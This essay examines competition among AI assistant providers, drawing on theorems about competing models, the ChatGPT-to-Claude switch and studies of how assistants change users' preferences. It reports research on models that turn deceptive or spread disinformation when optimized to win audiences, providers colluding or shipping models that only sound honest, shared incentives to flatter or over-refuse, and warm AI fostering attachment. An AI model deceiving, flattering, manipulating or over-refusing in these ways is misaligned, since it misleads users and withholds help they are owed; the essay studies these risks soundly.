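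Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July. Traffic to these models nearly tripled over those months, but total traffic grew almost eightfold. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

The best open models are no longer especially cheap. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, cost $15 per million tokens of output, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But it used unusually many tokens to reach an answer. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5. The same tests cost $712 with GLM-5.2, a slightly weaker open model.

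OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so the shift is evidence that operators can leave a provider when the savings are large enough. This ability to leave limits providers' power over operators more than their power over the people who use the operators' products. When Lindy changed models, the product its customers had chosen began to run on a different model.

### The switch from ChatGPT to Claude

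The largest known case of consumers leaving an assistant began with a dispute over a military contract. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and hours later OpenAI announced its own contract. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, puts the deal's value at up to $200 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it contained the same core safeguards Anthropic had asked for.

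Many users were not persuaded. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) cites Sensor Tower's estimate that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, compared with a typical daily change of 9%. One-star reviews in Apple's store rose 775% that Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Claude became the most downloaded app in the store, though ChatGPT was still right behind it, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

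Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from March 1 to March 5, according to later Sensor Tower data summarized in *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). Uninstalls of ChatGPT stayed high for longer and peaked at about 200% above average in the week of March 9–15. By June, ChatGPT's lead in downloads was still much narrower than before the dispute. Claude's share of the US market rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% over the year to May.

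The contract can't explain all of that growth. Claude had already climbed from 42nd place in Apple's app store into the top ten after Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking the new ads in ChatGPT, and it was also gaining business customers. ChatGPT kept growing despite the boycott, and its app passed a billion monthly users in May.

The episode counts against the idea that users are trapped. People shared guides to deleting their ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude, and many followed them within days. In response, Altman wrote on the Monday that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

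But users were reacting to a company's conduct, and ChatGPT gave the same kind of answers on Saturday as it had on Friday. The boycott is therefore weak evidence that people would leave over a change in an assistant's behavior, especially one that made no headlines. It also complicates Arrow's view that markets reflect people's tastes but not their values, since these users' views on how AI should be used in war led them to give up a product they had chosen. They could express that value only by changing assistants, so someone who objected to the contract but preferred ChatGPT's answers had to decide which mattered more.

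## What competition among a few providers can guarantee

The first welfare theorem does not cover providers with market power, but a few such providers may still serve users well if their interests differ from one another. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen even when every provider wants to steer its users. The paper's theorems involve no prices and can hold with only two providers.

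### Two drug makers with opposite biases

Collina and colleagues illustrate the idea with doctors who consult AI models that drug companies own or sponsor. Each company wants patients to get good treatment, but it also wants doctors to prescribe its own drugs. The general game has one user and several providers:

1. Each provider commits to a *conversation rule*, which determines how its model replies at any point in a conversation. In practice, it does this by training and releasing a model.
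2. The user learns what the rules are and decides how to question the models.
3. A case comes up. The user and the models may know different things about it, and none of them sees the whole truth.
4. The user and the models talk for a set number of rounds.
5. The user acts. The action and the truth together determine everyone's utility, including each provider's.

Providers choose only once, in step 1. The theorems concern the Nash equilibria of that choice, in which no provider could gain by changing only its own rule.

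Suppose a doctor has ten patients. Six need drug A and four need drug B. The models can identify which drug each patient needs, but the doctor can't. The doctor's utility *u* is the number of patients who get the right drug. Let *b* be the number of prescriptions for A minus the number for B. The maker of A has utility *u* + *b*, and the maker of B has utility *u* − *b*. Each maker would rather sell its own drug even to a patient who needs the other one.

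| What the doctor does | Doctor (*u*) | Maker of A (*u* + *b*) | Maker of B (*u* − *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribes A to everyone | 6 | 16 | −4 |
| Prescribes B to everyone | 4 | −6 | 14 |
| Gives every patient the right drug | 10 | 12 | 8 |

If A's maker had the only model, the model would reveal nothing and the doctor would prescribe A to everyone. With two models, that outcome is not an equilibrium, because B's maker could switch to an honest model and raise its utility from −4 to 8.

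The same reasoning rules out every other bad outcome. The biases cancel, so the makers' utilities always add up to 2*u*. If the doctor gets less than 10, the makers together get less than 20, and at least one of them gets less than it would if every patient got the right drug. That maker can ensure every patient gets the right drug by making its own model honest, since the doctor can then ignore the other model. So all ten patients get the right drug in every equilibrium. An equilibrium exists because, when both models are honest, neither maker can change what the doctor learns by changing its own model.

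The biases don't have to be equal or cancel exactly. *Market alignment* holds with error ε if there are non-negative weights *w*, adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that

|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

for every possible action and truth, where *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the providers' utilities. Nobody has to know the weights or combine the models' answers, since the weights appear only in the proof. The proof uses the approximation twice, so the user ends up within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would provide.

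Hearing from both sides is not enough if the two sides ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give an example with a prosecutor, a defense lawyer and a judge, in which two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge's utility is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and it always equals the sum of the lawyers' utilities. If each lawyer acts as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defense lawyer vouches for all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as by convicting everyone, but would get 2 with full information.

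### Three versions of the guarantee

Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems, all of which require market alignment. The theorems differ in their assumptions about how the user behaves and in the other conditions they require.

| How the user behaves | Further condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to every model and makes the best use of the answers | A perfectly aligned model could teach the user exactly which action is best | Within 2ε of a perfectly aligned model |
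| Reports honest estimates in every round, then chooses with some randomness | The user's knowledge and the models' knowledge are substitutes | Within 2ε of full information, less some further losses |
| Evaluates every model, then uses only the best one | None | Within 2ε of a perfectly aligned model |

The condition in the first row ensures that the user does the same thing whichever provider becomes honest. Without it, the prescriptions might depend on which drug's maker offered the honest model and which the slanted one, and the proof would fail.

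In the second version, an honest model only has to give the user approximately correct estimates. Knowledge is a substitute when it is worth less to someone who already has the other party's knowledge, as with two blurry photographs of the same scene. Two halves of a password are the opposite case, since each is worth more to someone who has the other. The user chooses noisily, as in Donahue and Raghavan, and a larger λ (their 1/β) means less noise. The noise helps the proof because small differences in the user's beliefs then cause only small differences in the user's actions. It lowers the user's utility by at most log(number of actions)/λ.

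The further losses in this version are large unless the conversation is extremely long. With two possible actions and biases that cancel exactly, the formula guarantees the user a result within 0.25 of the full-information result, on a scale from 0 to 1, only after more than 10²³ rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and real conversations may do far better, but the theorem does not guarantee that for conversations of ordinary length.

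The version where the user chooses one model is the closest to how people choose assistants, and it needs the fewest assumptions. Any provider could win the user by switching to the ideal conversation rule, and the user would get the same result whichever provider switched. The providers the user turns down still care what the user does. For example, a drug maker cares what a doctor does after consulting a rival's model.

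Collina and colleagues also simulated small games of this last kind, with up to six providers, and calculated the worst equilibrium for the user in each. It was never worse than the theorem's bound and usually better, although in some games it equaled the bound. In most cases, much of the benefit came from adding a second provider to a monopoly.

### Whether real biases cancel

Market alignment could arise from opposed commercial interests, as with the drug makers, or from independent mistakes. If every provider tries to match the user's utility and misses at random, the errors average out across many providers. With ten possible actions and ten possible truths, the formula of Collina and colleagues calls for 415 independent models to give a 95% chance that their simple average is within 0.1 of the user's utility for every combination of action and truth. Better-chosen weights could reduce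 that number, but real models' errors are unlikely to be independent when companies train them on much of the same text.

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, instructed to judge like an ordinary person, stood in for the user. The same model, given 100 rewordings of those instructions, stood in for the providers. The best weighted combination of the 100 simulated providers had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single provider.

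A similar test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, with the average human rating as the user's utility. Mean squared error fell by about 71% when the weights had to add up to 1 and by about 75% when they did not. A simple average was less accurate than the best single model. The percentages make the improvement look larger than it is because they measure squared errors. A 52% cut in mean squared error reduces the typical error by about 31%, and a 75% cut halves it.

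The last test used OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions with answers from real people and from nine language models. Weighted combinations of the models again matched individual respondents better than the best single model did.

All three tests measure how models answer questions, while the theorems are about what providers want. Rewording one instruction a hundred times doesn't reproduce the influence that sponsors and shareholders have on a provider. The tests also average the error over many cases, but the theorems apply only if it is small in every case that could matter. The tests make it plausible that a varied set of models surrounds most people's opinions, but they don't establish that companies' interests cancel out.

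### Many users, with tailored or common models

One doctor is a simple case, because users of real assistants want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the analysis to many users, each of whom picks one model. They use two conditions:

- *Weak market alignment*: each provider's utility is approximately a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action. Each user's utility is close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern that user.
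- *Strong market alignment*: each provider's utility is close to a weighted combination of the users' own utilities, and every user counts for something with at least one provider.

All the weights are non-negative. Strong market alignment implies weak market alignment, but weak doesn't imply strong. For example, drug makers whose biases cancel out for every doctor meet the weak condition but not the strong one, because each wants to sell its drug to patients who would be better off without it.

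When providers can tailor a model to each user, weak market alignment is enough to guarantee that every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider. The drug-maker argument works for one user at a time, because a provider can offer that user something better without changing what anyone else gets. Only some of the providers have to meet the condition, and the others can't undo the guarantee. But the aligned provider in this comparison uses only information the qualifying providers have in common, so users aren't guaranteed to benefit from what only one company knows.

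The guarantee can fail when each provider has to offer everyone the same model. Suppose two shops can each keep their current supplier, which is worth 0.1, or switch to one of 20 new ones, of which one is worth 1 and the rest nothing. A random switch is worth 0.05 on average, so without advice both shops keep their current suppliers. Two providers know which new supplier is the good one. The first provider gets 1/3 if shop 1 finds it and 2/3 if shop 2 keeps its current supplier. The second provider's payoffs are the same with the shops swapped.

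With common models, both providers revealing nothing is an equilibrium. Each gets 2/3, and a provider that named the good supplier would get only 1/3 because both shops would switch. With tailored models, the first provider tells shop 1 which supplier is good, and the second tells shop 2. Each shop then gets 1 instead of 0.1, and each provider gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. Collina and colleagues compare their result to one from 1988 by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, in which firms that can charge each customer a different price lose their profits to competition.

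A provider with a common model could try to restore tailoring by asking users who they are. This fails here because shop 2 would claim to be shop 1. It can work under strong market alignment, where providers want users to do well and each user likes the version meant for them best. Users then have no reason to lie, and the guarantee holds if they lose little by spending a round of the conversation on identifying themselves. It also holds if a single model can give every user all the information its provider has.

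Even then, a new user can make a common model worse for everyone else. In another of the paper's examples, a provider gives its only user honest advice worth 1. Then a second user joins, and the provider would rather keep this one ignorant. Since both users would get the same advice, the provider stops giving any, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. With tailored models, existing users keep their guarantee no matter who joins.

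Collina and colleagues tested these conditions on OpinionQA, this time treating demographic groups as users. The fitting error was 30–40% larger for strong market alignment than for weak market alignment, though the two errors measure somewhat different things. Very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest political group to match.

Coverage was a bigger problem. With a common model, the guarantee allows a loss of 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight any provider gives the user. When only one model was available, 1/λ for the worst-covered group ranged from about 7 to over 10,000, depending on the model. Even at 7, an ε of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two models typically cut 1/λ by orders of magnitude.

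Consumer assistants that remember their users are closer to the tailored case, while open-weight models and anonymous developer access are closer to the common one. Open weights limit what a company can charge, but on this theory they are less favorable for getting good advice, at least until an operator adapts them. Tailoring also has a risk, because the theorem assumes that users can tell which model serves them best. If a user can't tell, a provider that knows them well could use that knowledge to mislead them.

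### Firms that compete for market share

In both of these papers, providers care about what users do and not about who advises them. Most companies also care about being chosen. In *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), for example, a provider earns its market share times its profit margin. If a single user could judge every model, equally capable firms that wanted to be chosen would have to offer the best model they could, whatever their biases. With many different users and one model per firm, competition for market share can help or hurt.

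Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, study firms that make predictions about users. Each user picks at random among the firms that get that user's case right, and welfare is the share of users for whom at least one firm does. Suppose two firms are both right about the same 70 of 100 users, so each gets 35. One firm switches to a model that is right about only 60 users, but 30 of those are users its rival gets wrong. It now gets those 30 and half of the 30 that both firms get right, for a total of 45. Its rival gets the other half and the 40 users that only it gets right, for a total of 55. Both firms gain users even though one became less accurate, and welfare rises from 70% to 100%.

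Einav and Rosenfeld found the same pattern in real data on criminal defendants and on incomes. The firms started with the same classifier and took turns adjusting to each other. Welfare rose by 17% to 52% with two firms, depending on the dataset, and by 23% to 64% with six. Better data could reduce welfare, because firms that make few mistakes leave their rivals few neglected users to specialize in. In one experiment with two firms, welfare reached its maximum of 1 when the firms could see only two facts about each person, but was 0.84 when they could see everything.

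Competition can also push firms toward the same model. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) consider platforms that choose from a shared pool of models, as a design tool does when it licenses an image generator. In their example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users. One model scores 0.90 with group A and 0.35 with group B, and another scores 0.85 and 0.80. Each platform adopts a different model, so group A gets 0.90 and group B gets 0.80, an average of 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it and the average falls to 0.84.

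A new model that scored 0.92 with group A and 0.76 with group B would have this effect. In this game, a platform earns its share of users times the quality they get. If one platform has adopted the new model, the other can keep group B with the old one and earn 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. If it also adopted the new model, it would get half of all users at an average quality of 0.84 and earn 0.42. So it switches, and group B loses the model that suited it best.

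In simulations by Wei and colleagues with five image generators and six groups of users, adding platforms instead of models often raised welfare, though never to the best achievable level. They also prove that a new platform does no harm if it adopts its most profitable model and no existing platform wants to change its own model in response, because users then keep every option they had before.

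The two papers therefore disagree less than their main results suggest. Competition for market share helps users when a firm gains more by serving people its rivals neglect than by splitting everyone else with those rivals, and it hurts users when the firm gains more by copying the leader. Noisy choices, as in Donahue and Raghavan's model, can add to the incentive to copy.

### Deception, collusion and shared biases

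An honest model wins the doctor over only if the doctor can tell that it is honest. If the results of treatment take years to appear, B's maker might do better with a model that merely sounds honest and recommends B. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that optimizing language models to win over simulated audiences made them less truthful, even when they were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to real people, but the incentive to win over an audience is the same one that rewards flattery.

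The theorems of Collina and colleagues also assume that users draw the right conclusions from what they learn and that providers reach an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute. Providers must also stick to their conversation rules, so the theorems do not cover a company that updates its assistant after people have evaluated and chosen it.

In the original drug example, the makers' utilities add up to 2*u*, so no collusive agreement about their models could leave both of them better off than honesty does. This changes if one maker has more at stake and can pay the other. Suppose A's maker has utility *u* + 3*b*. The biases still cancel, with a weight of 1/4 on A's maker and 3/4 on B's. But if both models reveal nothing, A's maker gains 20 compared with honesty and B's maker loses 12. A's maker could then pay B's maker any amount between 12 and 20 to keep its model from revealing anything,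 and both makers would be better off, but four patients would get the wrong drug. The two providers advising the shops would not need a payment to collude, since both do better if neither reveals anything.

Firms might reach such outcomes without an explicit agreement. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports simulations in which language models set prices for competing firms. In a market with differentiated products, their high prices reduced total welfare by 12.9% to 15% compared with ordinary competition among the same firms, while a joint monopoly would have reduced it by 13.7%. This evidence is about prices, and nobody has established that providers coordinate on how their assistants behave.

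A bias that all providers share is a more basic problem, because it breaks market alignment. Suppose both drug makers favored A, with utilities *u* + *b* and *u* + *b*/2. Every weighted average of the two would then contain at least half of *b*. For a single patient, whose treatment is worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, ε would be 0.5. The guarantee would then allow a loss of 1, which is the most the patient could lose.

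Biases from rival sponsors or opposite political leanings can cancel out across providers. But if every provider earns more when people keep chatting, each has some reason to flatter them, and if all providers fear the same lawsuits, they may all refuse too much. Adding another company with the same business model would not offset these biases.

### Comparison with the first welfare theorem

The first welfare theorem guarantees only efficiency, and an efficient market can still leave Ben with very little. The guarantee for tailored models covers each user separately and does not depend on anyone's budget, so it is stronger for a user with little money. But that guarantee assumes users pay nothing and can pick any provider, so it does not help someone who cannot afford the only honest model. It also takes the list of providers as given, so it does not account for fixed costs or missing variants.

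The guarantee covers only the user's own utility, and a model perfectly aligned with a spammer would help send spam. Suppose most providers would rather not help, but one cares only about what its users want. Market alignment then holds exactly, with all the weight on that provider, and in every equilibrium the spammer does at least as well as with a perfectly aligned model. In the mathematics, a provider's concern for third parties is equivalent to a sponsor's commission, since both are departures from what the user wants.

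Like the first welfare theorem, these results take the user's goals as given. The doctor has the same utility function before and after talking to the models, so the theorems do not apply to an assistant that changes its users' goals along with their beliefs.

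## Fixed preferences: whether assistants change what users want

Even with well-informed users and no market power, the first welfare theorem holds only if people's preferences stay the same whichever assistant they use. Preferences are *endogenous* when the product or market they are used to judge also changes them. An assistant could plausibly change its users' preferences, since many people talk to one every day.

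### One user with two rankings

Suppose Mia values an independent-minded assistant at $6 a month and a flattering one at $4. After several months with the flattering one, she values the independent one at $3 and the flattering one at $7. Her tastes have changed, since she was not mistaken before and has learned no new facts about either assistant.

Each assistant costs $3 to provide and sells for $3. If Mia has been using the independent assistant, she keeps it, because it leaves her $3 better off, compared with $1 for the flattering one. If she has been using the flattering assistant, she keeps that, because it leaves her $4 better off and the independent one would gain her nothing. Both outcomes are competitive equilibria, and each is efficient by the preferences Mia has in that outcome, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

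Mia's 7 for the flattering assistant and her 6 for the other don't show that she is better off with the flattering one, because the two numbers come from different rankings. Similarly, someone who takes up smoking may come to pay more for cigarettes than they ever paid for sweets, but this doesn't prove that smoking improved their life. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

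At equal prices, Mia would never have started with the flattering assistant, but its provider could give it away for four months. She would then gain 4 from it, compared with 3 from the independent one. The free period would cost the provider $12. Afterward, the independent assistant would be worth no more to Mia than its price, so the provider could charge her nearly $7 for the flattering one and recover the $12 in about three months.

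This works only if no rival sells the same kind of flattery for $3. Otherwise competition would bring the price back down, and nobody would recover the cost of changing Mia's tastes. A provider therefore has the most to gain from creating a taste for something only it sells, such as a particular personality or an assistant that remembers the user's last two years.

### Which version of the user should count

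One way to save the theorem is to suppose that Mia has deeper, fixed preferences over whole futures, including futures in which her tastes change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued for something like this in 1977. If Mia foresaw how the flattering assistant would change her and chose it anyway, an economist could treat her choice like any other. But this requires her to foresee a lot when she accepts a free trial, and it still puts her earlier preferences ahead of her later ones.

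*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight standards for deciding which version of a person's preferences an AI system should serve. It finds that each either rewards the system for influencing people in undesirable ways or is too cautious to be practical. The table applies five of these standards, and a stricter version of a sixth, to Mia, assuming that her tastes change after three months with the flattering assistant and wouldn't have changed otherwise.

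| Whose judgment counts | Better assistant for Mia | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mia at the start | Independent | Locks in tastes she might outgrow |
| Mia at each moment, added up | Flattering, after nine months | Rewards changing her tastes |
| Mia at the end | Flattering | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Mia as she would have been without AI | Independent | Rules out changes for the better |
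| Mia after careful reflection | Unclear | Someone must decide what counts as reflection |
| All versions of Mia, who must agree to any switch | Whichever she already has | Permits few changes |

The second row is close to what a company does when it maximizes ratings or engagement over time. The independent assistant scores 6 every month, while the flattering one scores 4 for the first three months and 7 from then on. Their totals are equal at 54 after nine months, and the flattering assistant is ahead after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple settings with one irreversible change in preferences. If the changed person gives higher scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead will score best by changing them.

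Judging by prior preferences seems to remove this incentive, but it has its own problems. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order her a fast-food meal. Following her first instruction could protect her from a moment of weakness or hold her to a decision she has sensibly abandoned. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it. Competition also limits how far an assistant can hold users to their prior preferences in practice, since Alice can order her meal through another assistant.

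Judging influence by a person's later preferences works better for education. A student who had no interest in poetry may later be glad that a teacher insisted on it. But a person whom an AI system has turned into a conspiracy theorist may be just as glad of the change. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome and influence that most would find sinister. Therefore, no formula that uses only those numbers can distinguish the two.

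That makes reflection attractive, because Mia might say after careful thought that she would rather hear the truth. But it is hard to decide what counts as careful thought, and whether the later Mia may use her flattering assistant for it. People in the sycophancy experiments often described flattering chatbots as objective, so they might see nothing wrong with asking one for help.

Requiring all versions of Mia to agree avoids choosing among them. Neither switch passes this test, since the move to flattery is worse by her first ranking and the move back is worse by her second. Carroll and colleagues use a milder test, in which every version must find the AI system at least as good as having no AI system. Both assistants pass it, so it doesn't decide between them. Agreement is more useful when there is a third option. If another assistant were warm in tone but independent in judgment, and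 worth 7 by Mia's first ranking and 8 by her second, both versions of Mia would prefer it to whichever assistant she has.

### Improvements that do not go in circles

Von Weizsäcker tries to preserve welfare economics by assuming limits on how preferences change. He calls preferences *adaptive* if people tend to favor what they are used to. They resist a change beforehand, but once it has happened they adapt and resist changing back.

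To see why this helps, suppose Mia instead tired of whichever assistant she had. After some months with either one, she would pay $1 to switch to the other. Each switch would seem like an improvement when she made it, but after two switches she would have her original assistant and $2 less, so her choices would be useless as a measure of progress.

In the original example, her tastes are adaptive. She needs at least $2 to accept the flattering assistant and then at least $4 to go back, so if she comes full circle, she is at least $6 richer. Von Weizsäcker proves that, under some technical conditions, adaptive preferences rule out losing circles like the first one. We can then rank outcomes consistently by calling one better than another if the person can get to it from the other through a series of steps, each of which she welcomes at the time.

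This ranking puts the flattering assistant plus $3 above the independent assistant alone. But it doesn't rank the two assistants when Mia has the same amount of money with each, because she would refuse to switch in either direction. Von Weizsäcker recognizes that where people start can affect where they end up, and that they may settle on an option that is only locally best. The approach also assumes that people prefer a series of changes that they welcome one at a time to staying where they are, even if they know their tastes will change along the way. Someone who dreads coming to need flattery would not have that preference.

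Changing tastes also provide an argument for markets. Von Weizsäcker describes entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have rejected in advance but approve of once they have adapted. A majority vote would have blocked these products. But Mia also comes to approve of her flattering assistant, so later approval can't show which of these products were worth launching. Changing tastes are a problem for voting too, because voters also use assistants. The preferences a vote counts depend on whether it is held before an assistant's release or a year later.

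*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests replacing preferences as the final standard with norms for what a good assistant does, negotiated by the people affected. Mia's assistant could then count as a bad adviser no matter how much she liked it. But people also disagree about those norms, so this approach still needs a way to settle disagreements.

### Galbraith, Hayek and created wants

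Economists argued about products that create their own demand long before chatbots existed. In *The Dependence Effect*, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) claimed that rich societies increasingly create wants through the same process that satisfies them. This happens passively when people want what their neighbors have, and actively when firms advertise. He concluded that "one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants". He compared someone who defends production this way to an onlooker applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel the squirrel itself is turning.

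Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that Galbraith's conclusion does not follow. He argued that hardly any wants beyond food, shelter and sex are innate. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, but this doesn't make literature worthless. Hayek also denied that a producer can determine what people want, because each producer's efforts are one influence among many, including rival producers and the example of other consumers. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine consumers' wants.

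Hayek's point about the origins of wants is convincing, and it applies to assistants. Someone who learns from an assistant to enjoy chess, or to expect clear explanations from a doctor, has acquired a want that is fully their own. A change in someone's tastes from using a product is not enough to condemn it.

His point about producers' weakness is less certain for assistants. An advertisement gives everyone the same message and competes with other advertisements, while an assistant can respond to one person's doubts in private for months. Other users' example also has less influence when nobody sees their conversations. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, contrasts buying fruit at a market stall with a lasting relationship whose contract leaves a lot open, in which one side may have both a reason and an opportunity to shape what the other wants. Bowles's example is a firm that employs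 people for life, but a subscription to an assistant also lasts, and it leaves most of the assistant's future behavior unspecified.

Bowles calls the result a kind of market failure, partly because one person's tastes affect other people in ways no contract covers. For instance, someone who learns to expect constant agreement may become harder to live with.

Galbraith's argument fits assistants best in a narrower form, in which a provider profits by creating a want that the user would not have chosen to acquire. Whether and how strongly this happens depends on how regular use affects people.

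### Changed beliefs and changed wants

An assistant can change what someone chooses without changing what they want. For example, it might lead a user to buy a cheap insurance policy by persuading them that it covers floods. If the policy does cover floods, the market now works better. If it doesn't, the user is misinformed, and correcting the belief would reverse the choice. A changed want would persist after such a correction, as Mia's taste for flattery does.

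Most large persuasion trials measure opinions about public issues, which mix beliefs with values. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations raised agreement with the model's position by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.9 points when the researchers combined the most persuasive methods. More than a third of the effect remained a month later. Training models for persuasion increased their effect by up to 51%, and instructions by up to 27%, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

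These are large effects for one conversation. But the models persuaded mostly by supplying facts and arguments, so much of the change was probably in beliefs, some of them false. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that assistants can misinform users than that they can give users new tastes. The models had also been asked to persuade, which people don't normally ask of an assistant.

Bowles offers a useful test for whether a person's wants have changed. A preference has to last long enough to explain what the person does outside the setting where it formed. If Mia enjoys a chatbot's praise only while she is using it, she is responding to that chatbot, but if she starts looking for praise from other assistants, her preferences have probably changed.

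### A month with a warmer assistant

The best evidence on whether assistants change what users want comes from a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The trial tested what the paper calls relationship-seeking AI, which jokes, simulates emotion, talks about itself and expresses interest in a continuing bond with the user. The researchers made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, from cold and formal to very warm. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that participants could not easily undo the effect by telling it to behave differently.

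They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants talked about personal and emotional topics, and others about political ones. The table compares participants who had either of the two warmer versions with those who had either of the two colder ones.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Warmer minus colder |
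|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the AI was, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in the future | +5.8 |

The warmer versions' advantage in engagement shrank because people tired of them and came to like the colder ones more. But at the end of the month, the warmer versions had still made people more likely to want AI companionship. This desire extended to AI in general, so it comes close to meeting Bowles's test. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session, warmth had no detectable effect on the desire for AI companionship a month later.

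Participants may simply have learned that a friendly AI is pleasant company, which would be a change in belief rather than in preference. This is hard to rule out, since they still found the warmer versions more engaging at the end. But if learning explained everything, we would expect their wish for more to grow along with their enjoyment or sense of connection. Instead, they felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially with the warmer versions, while their sadness at parting grew.

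Other changes in belief may also have contributed. People with the warmer versions became more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious, by 4.9 points. Someone who wants an assistant's company because they think it has feelings might stop wanting it if they came to think it has none.

Kirk and colleagues also found that, for about 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the AI rose over the month while liking for it fell. Ordinary variation in ratings would produce this pattern in some people even if the AI had no effect, so comparing warmer and colder versions of the AI is more informative. One more person fit the pattern for every 23 who had a warmer version instead of a colder one, and one more for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional topics.

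Over the month, the warmer versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. They improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect faded too. Attachment and the wish for companionship were strongest with the moderately warm version. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway between the unmodified Llama and that version.

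*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. Many activities may create some desire to continue when repeated daily, so a growing desire to use an assistant isn't by itself a sign of manipulation. With so few participants, though, the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those in the larger one.

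An effect of about 6 points in a month is far from determining what people want, so it doesn't meet the condition in Hayek's concession. But it is a causal effect of design on demand, and the participants spent less than four hours with the AI in total. Nobody knows whether the effect levels off or keeps growing over years of use. The trial also did not test a case like Mia's, because nobody chose between the same two assistants before and after a month with one of them. People liked the warmer versions better at both the beginning and the end, and there is no evidence that their ranking reversed.

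### Going without an assistant

If a want depends on regular use of an assistant, it should weaken when people stop using it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. A random half had to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites.

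Two weeks after the break ended, people in the 14-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time with AI than the others. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage records, the groups' usage did not differ significantly. The records are more trustworthy than people's estimates, especially since participants knew what the researchers had paid them to do. The break therefore seems to have changed people's reports of their AI use more than their actual use of ChatGPT. Two weeks may also be too short to undo a habit that took a year to form.

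The break slightly reduced loneliness, by 0.10 standard deviations during the two weeks and 0.16 two weeks later. People also saw more of others in person. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a recipe. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26% compared with 14%), and the 14-day group earned much more for complying, so effects this small need confirmation.

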